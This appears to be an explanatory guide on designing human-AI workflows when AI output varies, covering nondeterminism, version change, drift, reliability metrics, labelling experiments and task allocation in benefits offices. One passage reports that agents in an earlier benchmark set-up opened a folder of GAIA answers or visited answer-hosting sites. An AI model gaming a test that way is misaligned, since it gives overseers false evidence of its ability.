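# Designing human-AI workflows when the AI's behaviour is not fixed

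## What is a shared human-AI workflow, and why is the AI's behaviour not fixed?

A shared human-AI workflow is a sequence of steps, some done by people and others by an AI system, that leads to one result, such as a decision letter or a tested piece of software. Hospitals, public offices and software teams all use them. The AI is usually a large language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time. The term "AI component" covers the model, its instructions and its settings, because changing any of these can change the output.

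For example, a government office might use AI to help decide claims for unemployment pay. A claimant files an application explaining how the job ended, and the former employer sends its own account. The AI reads both, looks up the rules that apply and drafts a decision with reasons. A caseworker compares the draft with the file, then signs, corrects or rejects it, and the office sends the decision letter. Some weeks later, a quality team rechecks a random sample of decided claims. A claimant who disagrees with the decision can appeal.

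That office is a composite, but Nevada runs something close to it for unemployment appeals. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the state holds the hearing over Zoom and transcribes it, the AI compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, and a human referee receives a recommended decision to verify. In March 2026, officials expected the tool to produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The referee's review adds ten to thirty minutes. The tool has since gone into service, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent.

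Other offices divide the work differently. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Colorado trial in which the AI suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant or employer. The adjudicator edited them, and the AI had no part in the decision. In Michigan, an AI tool looks for errors in food-aid cases before staff approve them, as Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Choosing which steps go to people, which to the AI and which to both is called task allocation.

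All three arrangements have a "human in the loop", meaning that a person can overrule the AI's output before it affects anyone. The term doesn't specify how closely that person reads the output. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues for keeping the organisation in the loop as well, meaning the roles, habits and conversations through which staff decide how to use the AI's output. In his view, organisations can either use only systems of proven reliability or pair less reliable ones with strict human oversight.

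The provider supplies the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. In Nevada, Google is the provider and the state employment agency is the deployer. An organisation can also be both a customer and a supplier. Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, is making a tool for food-aid caseworkers on top of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The distinction matters because the organisation that can change the model is often not the one whose name is on the work.

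Suppose the office's AI drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, which would just meet the accuracy Nevada's contract required (nine correct decisions in ten). If caseworkers catch 70 of the 100 errors, their catch rate is 70%, and 30 wrong letters go out, an escaped error rate of 3%. If the AI's errors then rise to 150, the number of wrong letters rises to 45, even though the caseworkers work as before and still catch 70% of the errors.

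### What ordinary process design takes for granted

Designers can rely on a conventional machine step to give the same output for the same input, and to keep passing its tests until somebody edits the program, so an office can test the step once and then focus on the people. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* describes steps like this as decisions that follow clear, set criteria and need no discretion, such as renewing a jobseeker's payment when the person meets every condition. Work and Income, New Zealand's benefits agency, adds that this is not generative AI.

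People have never been fully consistent. Magesh and colleagues cite research on "benefits roulette", where the outcome may depend more on which adjudicator gets the case than on its facts. Offices have long responded to this with training, audits and rights of appeal. With AI, the software step, which used to be fixed, now varies too. This new variation has four sources: run-to-run variation, sensitivity to wording and settings, version change, and drift.

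### Run-to-run variation

Run-to-run variation occurs when the same version of the AI gives different outputs for the same input and settings. Most of it comes from how language models produce text. At each step, the model computes a score for every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

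Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support system has four possible next moves, each treated as a single token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of move i is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) ÷ [exp(s(1)/T) + exp(s(2)/T) + exp(s(3)/T) + exp(s(4)/T)]

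where s(i) is its score and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the four probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Sampling means drawing one move at random with those odds, so two runs on the identical request would make the same move only about 47% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). A lower temperature sharpens the odds: at T = 0.5 the lookup gets 87%. At T = 2 it gets 45%, and the chance of a flat denial climbs from 2% to 8%.

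One different token early in the output changes the text that every later token builds on. In a chat this may change only the phrasing, but in a workflow it can change what happens next. If the system escalates a case instead of running a lookup, it never gets the lookup's result. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects "active" records in one run and "active" or "pending" records in another, so a difference of a few characters returns a different set of people.

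The answers still differ even when the temperature is set to zero, which in practice usually makes the decoder always take the top-scoring token. Some deployers cannot choose that setting at all. Anthropic rejects any request to its Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models that sets the temperature to something other than the default.

The reason is that computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server that handles many users groups their requests into batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines on the chip split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request therefore goes through its additions in a different order when the server is busy than when it is quiet, and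 the scores differ in the last digits. This usually doesn't affect the text, but when two tokens are almost tied for first place, it can swap them, and the two texts diverge from that point.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI lab Thinking Machines argued for this explanation over the older view that the variation came from parallel processors finishing in random order. According to the lab, a server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same answers. But no user can see or repeat everyone else's requests.

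The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with openly available weights, at temperature zero, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers began to say Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are true, so the figure of 80 counts differences in text, not mistakes. When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

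That fix slows the model down. On a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, the lab timed 1,000 short answers at 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first version of the repeatable routines and 42 seconds with an improved one. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a larger slowdown on a shared server. With eleven ordinary requests running, the server produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines and output fell to about 415, a loss of 56%. They suggest this may be why repeatable operation is largely confined to debugging and verification. Their design lets the server run at full speed, re-checks short stretches of text under a fixed order of addition, and rolls back where the two disagree. It does this extra work only for requests that need repeatability. The problem persists in ordinary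 use, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) describes the same batch effect at temperature zero.

This noise affects some outputs more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it across several chips and models and found it negligible for tokens whose probability was close to 0 or 1, and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. The study measured tokens, not claims, so it doesn't show whether routine claims will come out the same every time while close calls will not. A claim can be legally difficult even when every word of the draft is easy to predict.

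None of these remedies makes an answer correct. If the top-scoring draft misreads a rule, a temperature of zero repeats the misreading every time that file is processed. During testing, Nevada's tool sometimes cited the wrong state law, and the agency had to correct that error directly because making the output repeatable would have preserved it. Automated systems other than chatbots can also make serious errors. Blake reports that a state review of 22,000 fraud findings by MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system for unemployment claims, which dates from 2013, concluded that 93% involved no fraud.

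### Wording and settings

An AI component can also change its answer when the question changes in ways a person would consider irrelevant. One claimant writes "I quit because the night shift was unsafe", while another mentions short staffing halfway through a long paragraph about a manager. A good caseworker would pursue the same point in both files, but the AI may notice it in only one. Staff can also vary the input. Colorado's adjudicators could type instructions to the model, so two of them working on the same claim could give it different inputs and get different questions back.

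Switching off sampling does not help here, since a model can answer each of two wordings consistently and still give a different answer to each. The person who typed the request also cannot see much of the input. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a system assembles the model's input from retrieved documents, stored memory and policy text, and that if any of these has changed, the second call is not a repeat of the first. The benefits office can freeze its own instructions and settings, but it cannot control how claimants write.

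### Version change

A version change is a change in behaviour that happens because someone altered or replaced the model, its instructions or its settings. Sometimes the deployer causes it by rewriting an instruction, but often the provider does, on its own timetable. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show the pace. The company launched Claude Opus 5 on July 24. On August 5 it retired Claude Opus 4.1 and recommended Opus 5 instead, and all requests to the old model then returned an error. On August 20 a new release of its toolkit for Python programmers dropped the temperature setting. The company released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1.

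The retired model's identifier includes the date August 5, 2025, exactly a year before the model was withdrawn. Nevada approved its contract with Google in August 2024 and was still some weeks from launch in March 2026. Google is a different provider with its own schedule, but the comparison shows that an agency can take longer to test an AI component than a provider keeps a version available, and test results apply only to the version tested.

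Deployers can partly avoid this problem by running a model whose weights they hold themselves. Colorado's trial used a fine-tuned version of Meta's openly available LLaMA-3 8B inside the agency's own computing environment. The agency did this to protect claimants' data, but it also means that no outside company can withdraw the model. However, Colorado could not use the strongest commercial systems, which run only on their owners' servers. It would also have to manage its own upgrades, and even an upgrade it chose would affect staff who had learned how the old version behaved.

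### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in results that happens while the AI stays the same, because the cases or the surroundings have changed. It could soon affect SNAP, the American food-aid programme. GovExec (2026) describes state and local agencies scrambling to comply with rule changes that Congress made in July 2025, including wider work requirements. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks reach SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in 2027, and states are handing some of the extra checking to AI. An AI component that drafts letters from last year's rules would keep writing them just as fluently, but more of them would be wrong as more households came under the new rules.

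Some of this has a technical answer. Code for America's tool looks up current federal, state and county policy for each question, so a rule change should reach the caseworker without a new model. A change in the people applying is harder to handle. When Magesh and colleagues chose historical claims for their work in Colorado, they excluded those filed before January 2022 because claims from the height of the COVID pandemic were too unusual. An office in a recession can't exclude unusual claims, and has to decide them with an AI component that it tested on claims from a calmer year.

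## How much do AI outputs vary, and how is the variation measured?

Thinking Machines counted distinct texts, but a benefits office can't learn from that count how often the same claim would get a different decision on another run, or how often the decision would be wrong.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed twelve measures that separate the two. They wrote them for AI agents, systems in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as looking up a booking and then issuing a refund. The measures fall under four headings that recur in the engineering standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars:

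- Consistency is how far an agent repeats its results when someone runs the same task again.
- Robustness is how well its results hold up when the wording or the surrounding software changes.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety, in the narrow sense they use, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how severe the consequences are.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents, because it is often unclear what counts as a failure and an agent can receive requests that nobody listed in advance. They instead measure behaviour on a fixed set of tasks, so a score may not carry over to other tasks.

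### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and notes p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all T tasks:

outcome consistency = [(2p(1) − 1)² + (2p(2) − 1)² + … + (2p(T) − 1)²] ÷ T

The score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves it. If the agent solves it in 4 of 5 runs, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.36. Solving it in 3 of 5 gives 0.04. Solving it in all five gives 1, and so does failing all five, because the outcome is the same in every run. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting that from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

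An early version of the paper miscalculated outcome consistency, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The formula used a small-sample correction that pushed the score below zero for every task with mixed results, and the software then raised those scores to zero. A task that succeeded in 4 of 5 runs therefore scored the same as one that succeeded in 3. Outcome-consistency scores from the early version aren't comparable with later ones.

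With few runs, the corrected score also averages above zero for an agent that succeeds or fails at random, like a tossed coin, because the agent will sometimes get the same result in every run by chance. Such an agent scores 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three, so scores should be compared with these averages, not with zero.

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how much their results vary between runs. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on every run of every task, the chance that it succeeds in all eight runs of a task is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Another agent might always fail on the same tenth of the tasks and always solve the rest. Its success rate is also 90%, but it gets 90% of the tasks right in all eight runs. With enough runs, outcome consistency is 0.64 for the first agent and 1 for the second. An office can work with fixed failures by finding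 out which kinds of claim go wrong and giving them to caseworkers.

The other consistency measures compare how the agent reached its result on each run. They cover which actions it took, in what order, and how much time and money it used. An auditor may care about these differences even when the outcome is the same, because each route to the decision needs its own explanation.

### Robustness, predictability and safety

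Robustness is accuracy under a change divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues made three kinds of change. They made one in five of the agent's calls to outside software hit a fault, such as a timeout. They altered formats, for example turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each request in five ways that kept its meaning but added the typos, abbreviations and fragments of ordinary typing.

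For predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether those ratings match results on average. The tester sorts the tasks into groups by confidence and compares each group's mean confidence, c(b), with the share of its tasks that succeeded, y(b):

calibration = 1 − the sum over groups of [n(b) ÷ N] × |y(b) − c(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total number of tasks. Suppose an AI component drafts 100 decisions. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 90%, and 35 of those (70%) are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 60%, and 30 of those (60%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first group and zero in the second, so calibration is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.90.

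A well-calibrated AI component can still be no help to a caseworker choosing which drafts to read. If it gives every draft 65% confidence and is right 65% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't separate correct drafts from incorrect ones. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate them. It is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect draft in which the correct draft had the higher confidence, so random ratings score about 0.5.

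To measure safety, the researchers had GPT-4o check the record of each run for breaches, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and rate their severity. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three headings, because an average would hide rare but serious failures. They acknowledge that using one language model to judge others introduces its own errors.

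### What the tests of 15 models found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that need web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline tasks from τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated customer and changes bookings under the airline's rules. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of these 50 tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. They planned five runs per task and set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it. The variation in those models therefore came from sources other than sampling, and the researchers note that models could be less consistent at ordinary settings.

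In the earlier set-up, agents could open a folder containing the GAIA answers, and some went straight to websites that host the answers. The final results come from a version that closes these routes.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The table shows figures for three models on the airline tasks, taken from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

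| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.329 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.728 | 0.567 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.890 | 0.720 |

Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate was about the same as GPT-5.5's success rate, roughly four in five. This makes their consistency scores easy to compare, because the formula treats success and failure alike. Two years of progress turned most of the failures into successes but made results only slightly more consistent from run to run.

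These scores fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. An accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78 runs (three on each of 26 tasks), and no whole number of successes out of 130 runs (five on each) gives that figure. Assuming three runs, GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 20 and Claude 3 Haiku on 19. The gain in consistency from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 is therefore only two tasks, which is too few to rank these models by. Variation remains in GPT-5.5, where about 13% of all pairs of runs on the same task ended with one success and one failure.

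The pattern is less regular on GAIA, which has more tasks. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google shows accuracy rising from 46.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released 13 months later. Outcome consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.84, but the combined consistency score, which includes the agent's route and costs, rose only from 0.70 to 0.75. The newer model's confidence ratings were closer to its true success rate on average (calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79) but less useful for identifying wrong answers (discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57).

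GPT-5.5 did worse on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model lists 62.8% accuracy and a combined consistency of 0.61, lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Consistency is only useful if the model is also accurate. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 models, at 12.9%, ties for the highest outcome consistency (0.84) because it nearly always fails.

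Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. For example, in both generations of Google models tested and on both sets of tasks, the smaller Flash model matched or exceeded the larger Pro model in outcome consistency. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem, but they didn't test that explanation.

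Most models handled faults and changed formats well, but rewording the questions still lowered their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its GAIA accuracy on reworded questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. For an office whose claimants all write differently, sensitivity to wording may matter more than variation between identical runs.

The comparison between accuracy and overall reliability is limited because the scores for faults and formats, which make up two ninths of the overall score, were already close to 1 for many models and had little room to rise. The evidence is stronger for the individual measures. Calibration clearly improved, while consistency improved little on some tasks and not at all for some new models.

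The tracker still covered the same 15 models in late November 2026. Its final update had added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The tracker did not include Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 (launched in July), so its results don't show how consistent the newest models are.

### Would a capable enough model make this unnecessary?

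Two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a set of tasks that a tester can identify, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that raising accuracy would be enough if it reached 100%, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. But they say that current models are far from this on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

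The objection is stronger for easy work than for hard work. The formula sets a minimum, because an agent's outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is its average accuracy. At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, which allows a great deal of variation, but at 99% it is 0.96. An office that uses AI for a simple step, such as pulling dates from a form, may reach that level through better models alone. Nevada's contract required nine correct decisions in ten, and at that accuracy the minimum is 0.64, the same score as the agent with random failures.

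Consistency also isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would work poorly if it produced the same ideas every time.

### Eight set-ups with the same accuracy

The Princeton tests score each task as a success or a failure, but much office work involves sorting things into categories, where an AI component can go wrong in many ways. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested how much the choice of set-up affects the labels. Yorke had GPT-4o label 1,200 questions from Prime Minister's Questions, the session in which members of the UK Parliament question the Prime Minister. Human coders had already sorted the questions asked between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics, and Yorke drew 60 from each topic that had enough.

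The default set-up ran at temperature zero and gave the model full descriptions of the topics, a rule for choosing between them and six worked examples. Seven other set-ups differed from it in ways that a reasonable organisation might choose, such as leaving out the worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the label, naming the historical period, and letting the model answer in free text.

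Yorke measured run-to-run variation by running the default set-up five times unchanged. On average, any two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the labels, and 65 questions (5.42%) changed label at least once. The labels were much steadier than GPT-5.5's results on the airline tasks, though the two figures measure different things. This is probably partly because a label is a single decision, while changing a booking takes many steps, each of which can go differently.

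The eight set-ups agreed with the human coders on between 68.2% and 70.3% of questions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But of the 1,199 questions that all eight labelled, 291 (24.3%) got different labels depending on the set-up. A manager comparing only the agreement scores would miss this and conclude that the choice of set-up hardly mattered.

| Labels from the eight set-ups | Questions |
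|---|---|
| All the same, and matching the human label | 717 |
| All the same, but different from the human label | 191 |
| Mixed, with at least one matching the human label | 215 |
| Mixed, with none matching the human label | 76 |

The 191 questions show the risk of checking an AI by asking it again in another way. All eight set-ups use the same model, so they can make the same mistakes, and comparing their answers would not reveal them. Some of the 191 may be errors by the human coders, and others have no single right answer. In 2006 an MP asked for help for a women's refuge in financial crisis. The coders and five set-ups filed the question under law and crime, while the other three chose social welfare. Yorke treats the human labels as a reference, not as the truth.

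Excluding the questions on which the set-ups disagreed makes the AI look more accurate without changing any of its labels. The default set-up's accuracy was 69.6% on all the questions and 79.0% on the 908 where all eight set-ups agreed. The exclusion also removed half of the questions on public lands, which changed the mix of subjects. A supplier could truthfully report the higher figure and mislead a buyer who didn't ask about exclusions.

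After Yorke adjusted for how the sample was drawn, the same five topics were the most common in every set-up. The order of the top two, government operations and international affairs, reversed in three set-ups but in none of the five unchanged runs. A report could therefore have safely described Parliament's main topics, but its choice of the leading topic would have depended on how the prompt was written.

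The design can't show how much of the 24.3% comes from the set-ups alone. Yorke ran the eight set-ups in April 2026 and the five unchanged repeats on September 1, using a general model name that didn't fix the version. If OpenAI changed the model in between, the difference also reflects that change. The gap between 24.3% and 5.42% also overstates the effect of set-up, because eight runs have more chances to disagree than five. Comparing pairs of runs is fairer. Each alternative set-up disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, compared with 2.78% for an unchanged repeat.

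The result may not generalise, because the experiment covers one older model and one task, and questions on rare topics make up a far larger share of the sample than of the questions Parliament heard. Yorke ran 17 set-ups but lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted, and could analyse only the eight whose labels and scores survived. Running the set-ups and the repeats side by side on a fixed version of the model would show whether timing affected the results, and an organisation could do this cheaply on its own cases.

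### The same review rule, with very different results

Many organisations want people to check only the outputs the AI is unsure about. Review routing is the rule that decides which outputs a person must check. Yorke tried a simple rule that flagged any label with a score below 0.99. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at one chosen point in its output.

With the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of the questions, and the unflagged labels were 83.6% accurate. When the model reasoned step by step first, the same rule flagged 0.9%, and the unflagged labels were 68.7% accurate, compared with 68.5% for all labels from that set-up. Across the eight set-ups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

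Yorke's experiment had no reviewers. If reviewers had corrected every flagged label, 64% of the labels would have skipped review with the default set-up, and 16.4% of those would have been wrong according to the human coding, so the escaped error rate would have been about 10.5% of all labels. With step-by-step reasoning, it would have been about 31%. Both rates would be higher in practice because real reviewers miss errors.

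The range is large partly because of a fault in how the procedure read the score. When the model writes its reasoning first, the procedure can read the probability at a point before the final label, and that probability may have nothing to do with the answer. Yorke therefore doesn't conclude that reasoning makes models overconfident. An office could still make the same mistake. If it kept its threshold and added step-by-step reasoning to the prompt, its review queue would shrink from 432 of 1,200 items to about 11, even though the AI would make slightly more errors.

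## Which steps should go to the AI, which to people, and which to both?

Yorke's review rule assumed that the AI labels every question and people check some of the labels. The benefits office could instead let the AI decide the easy claims alone, have caseworkers decide first and the AI look for mistakes, or keep the AI out of some steps. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have been dividing tasks between the two since the 1950s, and some of their methods still apply.

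### From fixed lists to levels of automation

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, that listed what people and machines each do better. According to the list, people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts long afterwards and using judgement, while machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, calculating and doing repetitive work. A designer could use the list to assign each task in a job to whichever did it better.

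A language model fits neither column of Fitts's list. It can pick out patterns in a claimant's letter and improvise a reply, which the list gave to people, but it may treat the same file differently on two runs, which is a weakness in the repetitive work the list gave to machines. A list of its strengths also goes out of date whenever the provider replaces the model.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) treats the choice between person and machine as a scale. As *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises it, the model splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides and acts regardless of the person. At level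 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time.

The scale distinguishes between arrangements that all have a human in the loop. Nevada's tool recommends one decision, which puts it at about level 4 for choosing an action. In Colorado's trial, the AI helped adjudicators gather information, but choosing an action stayed at level 1.

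Both the list and the scale can mislead a designer who assumes that a task stays the same after part of it goes to a machine. A caseworker whose drafts now come from an AI, for example, has to compare the draft's reasoning with the file, a step that didn't exist before. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, by the consultant Dominic Furniss, traces this objection to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that automation turns operators into monitors and that people monitor badly when problems are rare.

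In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded the screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks of 48 freelancers doing 16 office and engineering tasks with any tools they liked. People who gave an AI tool one step of the task finished 24.3% faster than people without AI, and their workflows still closely resembled the usual ones. People who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging its output.

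The speed measurements are less reliable than the finding about how the work changed. Only about a dozen of the recorded workflows used AI, and in about three of those the freelancer handed over the whole task. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suggest that those who handed over everything had less expertise to begin with. The tools date from 2025, so newer ones may need less debugging.

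### Mapping each step, its owner and its handovers

Analysts can use hierarchical task analysis to find these new steps before the work changes. The analyst starts with the goal, breaks it into steps, and breaks those into smaller ones until each can be assigned to one person or system. The analyst also writes a plan, which gives the order of the steps and the conditions for repeating or skipping them. For shared workflows, the analyst adds who or what will do each step and what information passes to the next one.

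In an industrial example from Furniss, an operator originally checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With AI, the process has seven steps. The AI monitors the reading and alerts the operator, who reviews its recommendation and then confirms or overrides it. The AI adjusts the valve, the operator watches the result, and the supervisor reviews the AI's log and approves the change. The AI does three of these steps and people do four, one more than before.

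A map of the benefits office could look like this:

| Step | Owner | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect both accounts of how the job ended | Conventional software | The claim file |
| 2. Find gaps in the accounts | AI | Suggested questions |
| 3. Choose the questions and contact both sides | Caseworker | Answers, added to the file |
| 4. Look up the rules and draft a decision | AI | Draft, with the rules and passages behind it |
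| 5. Compare the draft with the file | Caseworker | Corrections |
| 6. Sign, correct or reject | Caseworker | Decision |
| 7. Send the letter | Conventional software | Letter, with appeal rights |
| 8. Recheck a random sample | Quality team | Errors, reported to the owners of steps 2 to 6 |

Step 5 is needed only because of step 4. The last column often shows where problems will arise. If step 4 passes on the draft without the passages that support it, the caseworker has to search the whole file to check one sentence. The plan matters too, because if an employer's answer arrives late, step 4 has to run again, and the new draft may differ from the old one in places unrelated to that answer.

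*Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) groups shared steps by whether the person and the AI work in sequence or in parallel. In the table they work in sequence, with the AI first. At Michigan's food-aid office, staff prepare the case first and the AI then looks for errors. In a parallel arrangement, the caseworker and the AI would each decide the claim separately, and the office would look into any disagreement. This saves no caseworker time, but the caseworker forms a view before seeing the AI's answer.

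The map has to describe the work people really do. On an intensive care automation project that Furniss worked on, researchers found that experienced nurses sometimes broke hospital rules by giving a low-risk drug without a prescription when a patient needed it urgently and no doctor was available. A system could have let the nurse record the dose and flag it for a doctor at once, but the nurses said managers would ban the practice if they knew. An AI component built from the official procedure would have blocked the nurses or pushed them to work around it.

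Some steps stay with people however well the AI performs. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how far people can hand tasks to AI agents, lists four barriers: the task needs physical presence, the law requires a person to do or sign it, it depends on personal trust, or the agent can't reach the systems or places involved. In the benefits office, the law may require a person to sign at step 6, and a phone call to a frightened claimant at step 3 may depend on personal trust.

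### Do people and AI do better together?

The AI and the caseworker could each do most of the remaining steps, so the office needs to know how well they work together. Researchers call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair does better than either would alone.

To combine experiments that used different scales, researchers convert each result into an effect size called Hedges' g:

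g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread, and a slight correction adjusts for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average member of the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. People with AI beat people alone (g = 0.64), but the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, highlight the finding that matters most for allocation. The pair beat both when the person was stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026),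 in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that most of these experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's language models.

In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis that covers only generative AI and is designed to update itself. AI agents search for papers, screen them, extract the numbers and recalculate the averages on a schedule. From 15,495 records, the agents kept 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. The results resemble those from 2024, although the two sets of studies hardly overlap. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

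Margondai and colleagues describe a trial of medical diagnosis that had the same pattern. Physicians using GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The new analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. The evidence was stronger for augmentation (p = 0.005) than for synergy (p = 0.031). This finding supports mapping the work and assigning its steps separately. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to split, and Vaccaro and colleagues didn't correct for the number of features they tested. They treat these results as ideas for new experiments.

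The other limits affect how far an office can rely on the averages:

- Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included a measurement of the AI alone, so the finding on synergy rests on far less evidence than the finding on augmentation.
- Real differences between experiments, as opposed to chance, account for more than 90% of the variation in results. An average of −0.35 therefore says little about any particular workplace.
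- Small experiments tended to report larger augmentation, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results.
- When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, the loss against the better of the two shrank to −0.20, though it remained statistically significant.
- The analysis pools speed, accuracy and creative quality, and a caseworker who is faster isn't necessarily more often right.

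The comparison with "the better of the two" also sets a higher bar than an office's own choice would. The researcher picks the winner after seeing the scores, so the winner is sometimes partly lucky. The office has to choose beforehand, and its AI may be better than its caseworkers in one month and worse in another.

### Success differs between neighbouring steps

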